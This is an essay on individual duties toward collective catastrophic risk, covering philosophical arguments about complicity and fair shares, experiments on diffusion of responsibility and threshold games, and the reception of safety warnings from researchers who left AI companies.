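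This argument hardly applies to Omar, who isn't taking part in the project by keeping quiet. One could try to extend it by saying that he should take part in the effort to stop the project. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, explains why this is difficult. Suppose someone asks why they should add a pint to Parfit's water cart if it will do no good. Answering that they would be doing their part doesn't help, because a useless pint doesn't seem to be a part of anything. If the pint counts because it expresses solidarity with the thirsty men, then holding up a supportive banner would count just as much, and the person could keep the water.

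Nefsky also criticises a simpler theory, by Wieland and van Oeveren, on which people take part merely by adding to whatever quantity causes the result. In her example, two starving hikers need granola bars from a machine that charges four dollars each and gives no change. One passer-by puts in five dollars and another ten, which buys three bars. A third has only a quarter, which wouldn't buy another bar, and it is hard to believe there is a moral reason to add it. The same problem arises with harm. If a villain is flooding a canal to drown someone, a rescuer who jumps in raises the water level very slightly but is not an accomplice. So even Lena doesn't take part merely by being on the payroll. Her work has to be of a kind that could advance the project, which is usually true of research but not of watering the office plants.

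### Helping without being pivotal

Nefsky's own proposal is that people can help to bring something about without being pivotal. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out the account, which Nefsky published in 2017. An act helps, or at least could help, if two things are possible at the time:

1. The outcome will fail to come about, at least partly because too few people acted in this way.
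2. The outcome will come about, at least partly because enough people did.

Nefsky holds that a person has a moral reason to act if success and failure are both possible. Her view can be illustrated by passengers bailing out a sinking ship with buckets. If the ship has infallible pumps that will start just before it is too late, a bucketful may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it is superfluous because the ship was safe anyway. If there are no pumps, and the passengers might or might not save the ship, each bucketful makes progress, even if the ship would have survived with one fewer.

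Nefsky calls such cases "open" and cases like the pump example "closed." If fatalists are right that the future is settled, they have no reason of this kind to act. But if the outcome is open, Omar has a reason to write, since the government may fail to act partly because it received too few letters. Lena has a reason to refuse even though a replacement is waiting, because the company would run out of replacements if enough qualified people refused. Nefsky's argument therefore supports both contributing to a good effort and staying out of a bad one.

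However, it may not support either very strongly. On Nefsky's account, the reason is stronger when more is at stake, when the contribution is larger and, probably, when the outcome is more uncertain. Asker argues that this reason can therefore be extremely weak. For example, regulation or new technology may affect the future of factory farming far more than shoppers do, in which case one shopper has only a small chance of making a small contribution. Nefsky criticised arguments from expected effects because they sometimes give reasons too weak to outweigh a person's convenience, and her own argument seems to have the same problem.

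The two approaches also differ very little when applied to extinction. Nefsky's doubts about sharp thresholds matter less here because humanity either survives or doesn't, so an act that could help to prevent extinction could usually also be pivotal.

Nefsky separates this from the question of why anyone should avoid taking part in a harm that is certain to happen. Her example is George, a chemist in a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who faces the same choice as Glover's weapons scientist. Many people feel that George has a strong reason to refuse the job even though someone else will take it. The idea of helping can't explain that feeling, because his refusal prevents nothing in the story. If Lena's case is like George's, she has to rely on an argument from complicity.

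### Fair shares

Omar might admit that his letter could help and still leave the writing to others. In *Pooled Beneficence*, Cullity (2000) considers people who put money into a common pool for a large number of needy people. One person's contribution may make no perceptible difference to anyone, although the same sum given directly to one needy person would have changed that person's life. Cullity denies that this justifies giving nothing, partly because any duty to help someone directly would remain. A person who thinks the pool is useless should therefore give the money elsewhere.

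Cullity (2023), in *Participatory Moral Reasons*, starts from the ordinary idea that when other people are doing something worthwhile together, you have a reason to join in on the same terms. You don't always have to join, but if you can't give the others a good reason for staying out, your failure to join may be unfair and therefore wrong. Cullity's examples include picking up litter and paying taxes. One taxpayer's money doesn't decide whether the state can function, but few people accept that as a reason to pay nothing.

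Budolfson points out that fairness depends on what others are doing. Someone who holds back is a free-rider if nearly everyone else is cooperating, but is only refusing to be exploited if hardly anyone is. This limits the argument more for existential risk than for taxes, since most people do nothing about the risk. Still, Omar benefits from the work of those who do campaign, and they could fairly ask why he can't spare half an hour for a letter. If many of Lena's colleagues have agreed to refuse such jobs, she would be taking advantage of their restraint by accepting one. If none of them has, accepting one wouldn't be unfair to anyone, though it might be wrong for other reasons.

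### What a group ought to do

Perhaps it is a mistake to start with what others are already doing. Schwenkenbecher (2018), in *We need to rethink our moral obligations to create a better world*, starts with what everyone ought to do together. Her main example is antibiotic resistance, which grows as people and farms overuse the drugs. No patient can stop it alone. She argues that:

1. Together we ought to follow the best pattern of action open to us, which here means using antibiotics less.
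2. My own restraint is part of that pattern.
3. So I ought to use fewer antibiotics, even if my restraint has no effect by itself.

In *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations* (2021), Schwenkenbecher adds conditions, including that people can solve the problem together but not alone, and that careful thought leads enough of them to favour the same solution. When these conditions hold, people can reason as a group, asking "What should we do?" and then working out their own part, even before they know what the others will choose.

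Budolfson's stampede example shows that a group's duty doesn't simply divide into duties for each member. A crowd is trampling people to death and ought to stop, but anyone who stops alone will be trampled to death, so each runner is allowed to keep running. Budolfson then gives every runner a button. If more than half of them press it, a harmless device puts the crowd to sleep. Each runner must now press the button but is still allowed to run. When acting alone would be useless or suicidal, people may instead have a duty to make joint action possible.

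*When to Start Saving the Planet?* (Hindriks 2023) develops this into a duty to join forces, which includes recruiting other people. Hindriks argues that good prospects should be enough to trigger the duty. He rejects the view that individuals have to act only once they know that enough others will, because recruitment takes time and the harm may occur first. On this account, people must act when their act raises the chance of success by enough, the overall chance is high enough, they have adequate reason to believe both of these things, and they have no good excuse. How much is enough depends on the stakes and on how demanding the act is. For example, shoppers helping a child look for a lost teddy bear in a mall may give up when they are unlikely to find it, but if the child is lost, they should keep searching even when the chance is small.

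Acting and recruiting often go together. To save a drowning swimmer, bystanders may need to form a human chain. One of them could stand on the beach and offer to go in if the others will, but starting to run towards the water is usually more persuasive. Someone who urges others to drive less and then leaves in an SUV will convince few of them. Omar can ask friends to write too, and he will be more convincing once he has sent his own letter. Lena can tell other candidates that she is refusing and why, instead of quietly declining.

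Urgency matters even more for a one-off catastrophe than for climate change. People who cut emissions late can still prevent some warming, but a movement against a fatal experiment achieves nothing if it reaches its full size only after the experiment. Hindriks's requirement that the overall chance of success be high enough fits this kind of catastrophe less well, because raising humanity's chance of survival from 4% to 5% saves as many lives in expectation as raising it from 50% to 51%. The duty he defends also depends on how much an act changes the chance of success, so it would not hold if the act changed nothing. His argument does add that people should count the effect they have through others.

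### Rules, character and integrity

Lena could also ask what would happen if everyone in her position took such a job. The underlying argument is that it is wrong to follow a rule that we could not want everyone to follow. Sinnott-Armstrong and Budolfson reject this argument as applied to driving. Professional baseball players do nothing wrong, even though we would starve if everyone played baseball all day instead of growing food.

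A defender can answer that the players follow a more sensible rule, which is to play baseball as long as enough other people farm. Everyone could follow that rule without starving. Lena's excuse relies on a worse rule, which is to take the job as long as someone else would take it anyway. If all the candidates follow it, each takes a job because the others would, and the company fills every post, though they could have left the posts empty by all refusing. So this form of the argument does reveal a flaw in the appeal to replaceability.

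*What If Everyone Did That?* (Salomon, 2025) argues that the question in its title suits free-riding, but that moral theorists were wrong to make it the basis of all morality. A rule that would be best if everyone followed it can do great damage when some people don't. It might be best if every country destroyed its weapons, but a country that does so alone may only invite an invasion. Similarly, even if it would be best for all companies to stop work, it doesn't follow that a careful company should stop alone. The question has a clearer answer for Omar, because if everyone waits for someone else to complain, the public will never be heard.

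Other philosophers focus on a person's character instead of a rule. *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality* (Hiller, 2023) mentions several who do so for climate change. Dale Jamieson thinks that even utilitarians should develop lasting green habits instead of calculating the effect of every act. Marion Hourdequin and Trevor Hedberg appeal to integrity, the fit between what people care about and how they live. On their view, someone who cares about the environment should try to avoid emissions even if the effect is limited. Lena would lack integrity if she told her friends that the technology might kill everyone and then helped to build it for the salary.

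But integrity alone doesn't settle what she should do, since she might take the job because she is worried and hopes to make the project safer. Nefsky adds that people don't show a lack of concern when they skip a gesture they know to be useless, as the passer-by with the quarter does. The better argument for good habits is that people can't predict when they will need them. A researcher who is used to speaking plainly about risks will probably also do so in the one meeting where it makes a difference. This argument again depends on likely effects, but over a whole life. It gives Omar, too, a reason to make a habit of speaking up, though it doesn't settle how often he should.

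### Risks of unknown size

Lena might say that she can ignore the danger her work would add, since nobody can measure it. Hiller accepts that people have to ignore many risks. Making tea risks a burn and emits a little carbon dioxide, and it would be absurd to weigh both every time. Hiller's rule of thumb is that if you are reasonably ignoring one consideration, you may also ignore any others that matter no more.

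Drivers can't use this rule to ignore the climate, because nobody knows whether crashes do more harm than exhaust. American roads have about 1.11 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. If each death takes away 40 years of life, the crashes take about 44 years. Using estimates by the philosopher John Broome, Hiller calculates that the exhaust from the same distance takes between 17 and 220 years of life from other people. The climate harm could therefore be anywhere from less than half the harm from crashes to five times as much. Hiller warns that these figures are rough and that the marginal harm may differ from the average.

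Hiller thinks that the best time to consider such risks is when people make larger plans, such as where to live and whether to own a car. Choosing a career is a decision of that size. Lena can reasonably ignore the risks of a single afternoon's work, but not those of the next ten years. The argument applies even if she doesn't know the exact probability, as long as she has a specific reason to think that the work is dangerous. Without that requirement, the argument would forbid everything, since any act might have terrible consequences that nobody has thought of.

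This duty does depend on the difference Lena might make, since she would have no reason to worry about a risk she knew to be zero. But it applies even if she doesn't know the size of the risk, so she can't use that uncertainty as an excuse, as almost everyone who works on a new technology otherwise could. Omar has no such duty, because he doesn't impose a risk on anyone by staying silent. Like the argument from complicity, this argument supports only a duty not to contribute.

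### When similar people make the same choice

Lena's decision might also matter beyond its effects, because it is evidence about what other researchers will decide. Many with similar training and worries are considering similar offers. If she finds an argument for accepting convincing, a good number of them probably will too, even though her choice doesn't cause theirs.

Suppose 1,000 researchers receive such offers, each one who accepts adds one microdoom, and nobody else could fill the posts. Lena thinks about 80% of the other 999 will accept if she accepts, and about 70% will if she refuses.

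| Lena's choice | Others she should expect to accept | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 699 | 699 microdooms |
| Accept | 799 | 800 microdooms |

According to *evidential decision theory*, people should choose the act that gives them most reason to expect a good outcome. Lena should then compare the 699 microdooms she should expect if she refuses with the 800 she should expect if she accepts, so refusing looks about 101 microdooms better. According to *causal decision theory*, people should count only what their act brings about. Lena's choice doesn't affect what the other researchers decide, so her refusal removes exactly one microdoom. If she would give up the job to avert ten microdooms but not to avert one, she should refuse it under evidential decision theory and accept it under causal decision theory.

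Causal theorists object that evidential theorists confuse good signs with good results. If smoking were harmless, but a gene made people both want to smoke and die young, someone who gave up cigarettes would get a hopeful sign about their genes but wouldn't live any longer. Evidential theorists reply with cases of near-perfect copies, such as two identical computer programs playing a game in which both do well if they cooperate and both do badly if they defect. It seems foolish for either program to plan on defecting while the other cooperates, since that will never happen.

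Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but even someone who accepts the evidential theory should be cautious about the ten percentage points. By the time Lena decides, she already knows how much the salary tempts her and how convincing she finds the excuses, and she can infer from this most of what she could learn about her peers from her choice. If the final decision shifts her forecast by only a tenth of a percentage point, the correlation adds one microdoom instead of a hundred. The correlation also covers only people who are deciding in much the same way, so a researcher who refuses after months of reading moral philosophy may have few counterparts.

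This reasoning differs from universalizing because it concerns how many people will actually do the same, not what would happen if everyone did. It applies to Omar too, since his letter is a sign that people like him are writing. But correlation also multiplies mistakes, so if the letters would provoke a backlash, it is bad news that many similar people are sending them.

### How much these duties can demand

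Omar's duties have no obvious upper limit, because he can always write another letter or recruit another friend. *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) explains a limit proposed by the philosopher Liam Murphy, under which people have to do only what their share would be if everyone did theirs. Suppose that preventing a disaster would take ten million hours of work, and that ten million people could each give an hour. If only 10,000 take part, Murphy's limit allows them to stop after an hour each, with 99.9% of the work undone. To finish it, they would each have to give 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work.

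Murphy limits the duty because he thinks it unfair for willing people to take on extra burdens when others have failed in their duty. The post objects that fairness also counts against the limit, because the victims suffer unfairly from that failure and have far more to lose. This is a good reason not to stop after exactly one hour, but it doesn't show that the volunteers must give all 1,000, and there is no agreed stopping point in between. Duties not to contribute are usually easier to satisfy. Lena can comply by turning down one offer, although even that may be a great sacrifice.

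Emphasizing not contributing risks making people care more about their own innocence than about preventing the catastrophe. If George refuses the weapons job, it goes to a chemist with fewer scruples. Suppose that Lena could avert one microdoom by taking the job in place of someone reckless. Staying out would mean 8,000 more deaths in expectation, which is a lot to accept just to avoid being involved. Someone who thinks complicity matters can reply that if only results counted, anyone could get Lena to do terrible things by threatening to do something slightly worse. That is a reason for her to give her own part in a wrong some extra weight, but not unlimited weight. She should also distrust an estimate that taking a highly paid job is her best way to protect humanity, because the salary gives her a motive to believe it.

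*Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, by Holly Elmore, who campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, describes the opposite of the fatalist's problem. An over-responsible person believes that saving the world is their job and that they could do it if they tried harder, so every day the danger remains feels like a personal failure. Elmore writes that this feels like compassion and duty but is really "a delusion of omnipotence". Elmore's own remedy is to grieve over the lack of control and then carry on with "the next right action".

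This is one activist's experience and not a theory of duty, but it is consistent with the numbers. A career that averts ten microdooms saves 80,000 lives in expectation, but if a catastrophe is coming, that career will almost certainly not prevent it. Fatalists conclude that they need not try, and over-responsible people conclude that they have not tried hard enough. Both judge the work by whether it determines the outcome, but none of the arguments for a duty requires it to.

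## Experiments on responsibility and influence in groups

Researchers can test how people act when their part seems unnecessary, which is separate from the philosophical question of how they ought to act. In a laboratory, researchers can also count how often one person changed the result.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports the closest laboratory version of the excuse that one person's choice makes little difference. The researchers offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each if they agreed to the gassing of healthy young mice. Everyone first watched a video of how the animals would die. About half the participants decided alone, each about one mouse. The rest were in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and all chose at the same time. If even one member agreed, all eight mice were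 killed.

Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money. In the groups, 58.6% did. Since every one of the 16 groups contained at least one person who took it, all of their mice died. (Laboratories had bred these mice for research and would have gassed them anyway, so the experiment saved some, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

A difference of 13 percentage points in a sample of this size could be partly luck, but the result recurred in a second experiment with 481 people. This time participants could keep €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation of €120.

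In another 30 groups in the second experiment, members took turns choosing, and each knew what the earlier ones had chosen. While the donation was still intact, 32% of people (28 of 87) took the money, compared with 95% (145 of 153) once somebody had destroyed it. This is the best evidence that people were responding to whether they could make a difference. In the groups that chose simultaneously, people who thought their refusal might be decisive were also more likely to refuse. However, they gave their estimates after choosing and may have assumed that others had chosen as they had.

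People who care only about expected effects can have good reason to refuse the money when alone but take it in a group, so doing this doesn't show that groups make people irrational. If each of the other seven members takes the money with a probability of 58.6%, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.414⁷, or about 1 in 480. Refusing therefore saved a sixtieth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. Someone with such values who would pay €20 to save a mouse should refuse the €10 when alone but take it in the group, where refusing is worth only 33 cents to them.

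Surprisingly, the share who refused fell only from 54% to 41%, even though the expected effect of refusing fell by a factor of 60. One reason is that people greatly overestimated their influence. About half put their chance of being decisive above 10%. Another reason is that 17.9% of those who were certain their refusal would be useless refused anyway. Falk and colleagues think most of these refusers were following a moral rule, though a few may have misunderstood the task.

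The experiment doesn't show whether those people were right. On Kutz's view of complicity, everyone who took the money shares responsibility for the deaths of eight mice, however unlikely it was that refusing would have saved them. Andrew Fastow, who helped hide Enron's losses as the energy company's finance chief, judged himself similarly. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

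It is also unclear whether the effect grows or fades as people repeat such choices. When Falk and colleagues repeated the charity experiment without warning participants, selfish choices rose by another 12.5 points in the groups that chose simultaneously and hardly at all among people deciding alone. But Brütt, Schram and Sonnemans (2020), in *Endogenous group formation and responsibility diffusion*, had groups vote under a unanimity rule and found that the effect faded with repetition. They also let some people choose whether to join a group, and some joined to share the blame while others joined to make the group more generous. People who join a company that builds a dangerous technology could have either motive, since they also choose to join.

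### Bystanders

One person could cause the harm alone in the mouse experiment, whereas one person can prevent it in the situations studied in the older bystander research, so diffused responsibility affects the victim differently.

In the classic study, which John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, students talking over an intercom heard one of the others apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the fit ended. With one other supposed listener the figure was 62%, and with four it was 31%. People usually take this as proof that crowds are dangerous for victims. But if five real listeners had each gone for help with a probability of 31%, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them did so would have been

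1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%

which is practically the same as with one listener. The student having the seizure would have been no worse off, although each listener had become much less reliable.

*Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports an even more favourable result from games about sharing money. People gave less often when others could also give, but the recipients ended up with more. In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2020) works out when groups do worse. If nearly everyone would help when alone, being in a group can only reduce the victim's chance of getting help, because each person may rely on the others. Suppose 95% would help alone but only 40% would in a group of three. The victim's chance of getting help then falls from 95% to 78%. If only 30% would help alone and 20% would in a group of five, the chance rises from 30% to 67%.

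The size of the bystander effect also depends on the emergency. Peter Fischer and colleagues combined the earlier experiments in a 2011 meta-analysis. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites it as showing that the effect disappears in violent or dangerous emergencies and can even reverse. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* reports only that the effect was weaker when people saw danger. The second reading is safer, and it is enough to rule out a general law that people do nothing when others are present.

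According to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a 2025 review, Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security camera footage of real public fights and aggression in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that bystanders intervened in just over 90% of incidents. This is consistent with the seizure experiment, because the 90% is the chance that at least one person intervenes, and each bystander could still be less likely to do so than if they were alone.

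Someone worried about a dangerous technology usually can't see the victim or whether anyone has stepped in, as bystanders in a street can. Still, the difference between the two kinds of experiment is useful. If one report to a regulator would stop a reckless test, and each of ten employees has a 31% chance of reporting, at least one will probably report. If stopping the test instead requires all ten to refuse to run it, and each has a 31% chance of refusing, the test will almost certainly go ahead.

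### Discouraged by the people one can't help

People often give less to charity when they learn how much suffering their gift won't relieve. *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) describes an earlier study in which people were less willing to send clean water that could save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 250,000 than to send water that could save the same number in a camp of 11,000. This mistake resembles confusing the baseline risk with the personal difference, but here the size of the problem makes people do less instead of more.

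Västfjäll and colleagues looked for the same reaction with only a few children. They gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor for filling in a survey and then a chance to donate some of it. Students who read about one hungry child gave 26.5 kronor on average. Students who read about two, and knew their money would go to one of them, gave 20.2. But these students also didn't know which child they would be helping, and that alone could have made them give less. It is also unclear whether the students donated real money, because the paper describes them putting coins in an envelope and later calls the donations hypothetical.

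The other experiments measured feelings instead of gifts. In the largest, 543 Americans imagined helping one child and rated the "warm glow" they expected to feel from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 when the child was shown alone, 50.8 beside another child they couldn't help, and 47.1 beside six. In a smaller study, showing unpleasant pictures, such as one of a shark, in place of those six children also reduced the glow. So helping probably felt less good because something sad or frightening was in view, not because people calculated that their help was useless.

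This is a plausible explanation for some despair about existential risk, but there is little evidence that it affects what people do. The donation procedure came from a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, which found that people give more to an identified victim than to many anonymous ones. A 2024 replication found no such effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The replication didn't test how children who can't be helped affect giving, so it neither confirms nor refutes the Swedish result.

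### Paying to avert a shared loss

In the mouse and charity experiments, people could only give up money for others. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment using a game in which the players themselves are in danger, as they would be in an existential catastrophe. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, everyone puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, with no refunds, and then sees what the others gave. If the fund holds at least €120 after the last round, the players keep the money they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability they were told at the start.

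The obvious fair solution is for everyone to give €2 per round. The fund then grows by €12 each round and reaches exactly €120, and each player goes home with €20. If the fund holds only €50 after five rounds, the group needs €14 per round, so at least one player has to give €4 to make up for those who gave too little. If the fund holds less than €96 after nine rounds, the group can't succeed even if everybody gives €4, so contributing in the last round is futile.

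Milinski's team ran the game with 30 groups, ten at each level of risk.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Average kept per player if nobody contributes | Kept per player if everyone pays a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10%, the groups were better off failing, so their failure is unsurprising. The result in the first row is more surprising, because half the groups missed the target even though success was worth five times as much to each player as giving nothing. A high baseline risk made people contribute more, but not always enough. *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2024) found that the threat made no difference in a different kind of cooperation game that people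 played online.

Groups fail partly because each player would like the others to pay. In a newer version of the game, Milinski and Stefania Innocenti studied players who hold back and leave the fair players to cover the shortfall. Covering it can be the fair players' best response, since otherwise they lose everything, but they can't keep up if there are too many free riders. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* reports that even repeated damage didn't reliably make groups cooperate more, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a few smaller disasters will teach humanity to prevent a large one.

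Talking helps groups avoid a shared loss. In a 2011 experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, the software made three of the six players pay nothing in the first three rounds and the other three pay the maximum. When players then chose for themselves, the three who had been left richer still gave much less. Many more groups avoided the loss when players could announce what they intended to give, even though the announcements weren't binding. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages about mood and expectations also led to better results. The messages kept cooperative players from giving up when the group fell behind, though they didn't change the real free riders. So people who say publicly that a danger is still worth fighting may help mainly by encouraging those who already agree.

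### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's players knew they needed €120. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know how much is enough. They had 400 German students play in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents and another ten at €1. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost about €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then chose once how many chips to buy.

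When students knew the target was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine players bought their shares, the tenth was better off doing the same, because buying nothing saved €6 but lost €15.75. In each of the two groups that failed, one player bought far fewer chips than promised, which cost all ten players €15 each.

When the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded, since even €10 was more than the €6 a fair share cost. But when the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed, and groups bought an average of 77 chips. Only one of the ten groups passed 100, and its 107 chips gave it a 7% chance of avoiding the loss. When both the target and the loss were uncertain, three of ten groups passed 100. A computerised wheel then picked the targets, and all 20 groups with an uncertain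 target lost.

Once a group has 100 chips, each further chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to each player, on top of the usual 5 cents, so the chip is worth 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the whole group. Players who care only about themselves therefore won't buy it, but players who care about everyone equally should. If all ten had bought every chip they could, each would have gone home with €30. In a group that bought 80 cheap chips, roughly the average, each went home with €19.20.

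Cooperation collapsed even though, under uncertainty, each chip beyond a group total of 100 reduced the risk of disaster. The reduction was too small to make the chip worth its price to a selfish player. Many students still gave more than a selfish player would. The most common choice was ten chips, the number each student could buy cheaply, but ten chips each add up to only 100, which leaves the disaster certain.

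In an average group, one player who bought all 20 chips would have raised the total only to about 90, which was not enough to rescue the group. A fatalist in such a group is right that they can't rescue it alone, but only because everyone else has held back too.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg gradually narrowed the range. The middle column below uses the same arithmetic as before.

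| Where the target might lie | What another €1 chip was worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 chips | €0.20 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| exactly 150 | decisive if the others paid their shares | 80% |

Groups began to succeed only when a chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost. In their own experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people in Australia play the ten-round game. A quarter of them knew that the target was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After the fifth round, some of the groups that didn't know the target learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower of these two ranges increased cooperation, and it still didn't reliably prevent the loss.

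This is the most important result of these games for existential risk. Nobody will locate the danger point of a new technology to within a few per cent. Lowering the risk of extinction also benefits billions of people, whereas a chip benefited only nine others. As in the seat-belt example, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth about 21 minutes of life to one person, which wouldn't justify even an afternoon's work. All the people alive today would together gain about eight billion times as much. Self-interest worked well for the groups that knew their target, but it can't motivate this work, so anyone who makes a serious effort will have to do it because they care about other people or think it is their duty.

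### Can a few people move many?

In the experiments so far, each person could add only their own contribution, but people can also change what others do. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied how many committed people it takes to overturn a habit that everyone else shares.

The Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes ten online groups of 20 people. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed them a picture, and both typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched. Players saw only what their own partners had typed, but the whole group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began using a different name and always stuck to it, even when it didn't match their partners' answers. The researchers varied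 the number of confederates.

When the confederates made up less than about a quarter of the group, they failed to establish the new name. At a quarter or more, nearly everyone else switched to it. Doubling or tripling the payment for sticking to the old name didn't prevent the switch. In one case, a group of confederates that succeeded had only one more member than a group that failed.

The step is abrupt because players respond to how often they meet the new name. A player who meets it once in ten rounds treats it as a mistake. If it comes up more often, some players start to use it, which makes it more common for everyone else. Someone who joins a small minority may therefore see no effect for a long time, even though the next few to join will succeed only because of those who joined before them. As in the earlier threshold cases, the visible effect so far is a poor guide to whether one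 more person will matter.

Centola and colleagues expected the required share, a quarter in their experiment, to vary with the setting. Their players only wanted to agree on a name and had no reason to prefer one to the other, whereas an AI company's employees and investors have salaries or shares at stake. Without a committed minority, groups can keep a norm even when changing it would benefit everybody. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a large laboratory study in which people's preferences gradually turned against an established norm. Many groups kept the norm long after it had begun to hurt them, because nobody wanted to bear the loss from deviating first.

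In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) tested influence outside the laboratory. They recruited 48 media outlets, most of them small. Groups of these outlets published articles on a subject the researchers had approved, such as some aspect of immigration or the environment, in a week the researchers picked at random. Journalists usually write about what people are already discussing, so without the random dates nobody could tell whether the articles had started the conversation or followed it.

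Over the week, Americans wrote 13,166 more Twitter posts about the wider policy area than they otherwise would have. King and colleagues report this as a 62.7% increase relative to one day's volume, which implies about 21,000 posts on a normal day and an increase of around 9% over the whole week. This is still a lot for a handful of articles in small outlets, and the effect was similar across different groups of people.

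The study is good evidence that a few writers can change what a country talks about. It doesn't show what one writer can do alone, since the outlets published in groups and each already had an audience. It also doesn't show that more talk leads to better policy. If the outlets had been warning about a dangerous technology, some of the 13,166 posts might have come from people who now wanted to build it first.

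### How far the results carry over to extinction

Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 sources in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* and write that such games have taught us a lot about cooperation by simplifying the conflict between private and common interests. That simplicity also makes it hard to apply the percentages to other situations. Few people in these experiments stood to lose more than €40. Someone who gives up €10 to save a mouse might not give up a career to make a catastrophe slightly less likely, and someone who keeps the €10 might act quite differently if their children's lives were at risk.

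The direction of the effects is a better guide than their size. People behaved worse when they believed that someone else would do the harm anyway, and the effect was very large in the version where they took turns. A manager who tells engineers that a competitor will build the system regardless therefore probably makes them less careful, whether or not the claim is true. Falk and colleagues conclude that organisations should make individual members responsible instead of spreading responsibility.

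A group's decision rule affects the outcome even more than its members do. If the mice had died only when all eight members of a group took the money, and 58.6% of people had still taken it, the mice would have died in only about 1.4% of groups. A laboratory could similarly let any one of its safety reviewers stop a dangerous test. This would also let one overcautious reviewer block a useful test, as in the committee example in the discussion of the unilateralist's curse, but that may be acceptable when the possible harm is irreversible.

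Participants in a game know how their choices affect the outcome, but someone worried about extinction has to guess. An engineer's refusal to work on a system might be like refusing the €10 in a group of eight, where it makes no difference if one other person accepts. Or it might be like buying a chip, where each one lowers the risk. Most real projects are probably somewhere in between, because the builders can easily replace a few people but not a large number.

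The participants also learned how the game ended, and in the charity experiment this made them more likely to take the money. In the groups that took turns, 43% of the people who went first took it in the first round. Most of those who had refused then learned that someone after them had destroyed the donation anyway, and in the second round 77% of the people who went first took the money. Someone who works to prevent extinction doesn't learn the outcome after each attempt. They may overestimate their influence for years, as most of the students did at first, but they also won't have the experience that led so many of those students to give up.

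## What public warnings have been observed to do

People who warn the public about a danger can at least see how many people paid attention. Researchers who have left AI companies over safety have received very different amounts of attention.

### Three resignations and a letter

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several warnings from inside the industry. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post of 8 September 2026 passed 100 million views within days.

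Other reports give figures of a similar size. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports more than 115 million views one day after Coxon published, and Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) reports more than 150 million after two days. By then, Coxon had roughly 150 times as many views as Sharma had at the same stage. Seniority doesn't explain the size of the response, since Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, got a much smaller political response than Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months.

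The messages differed in content. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but in the line he quotes, Leike complains about one company's priorities. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". AI was only part of what worried Sharma, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Some of the gap may therefore come from what Coxon said, whatever effect the timing had.

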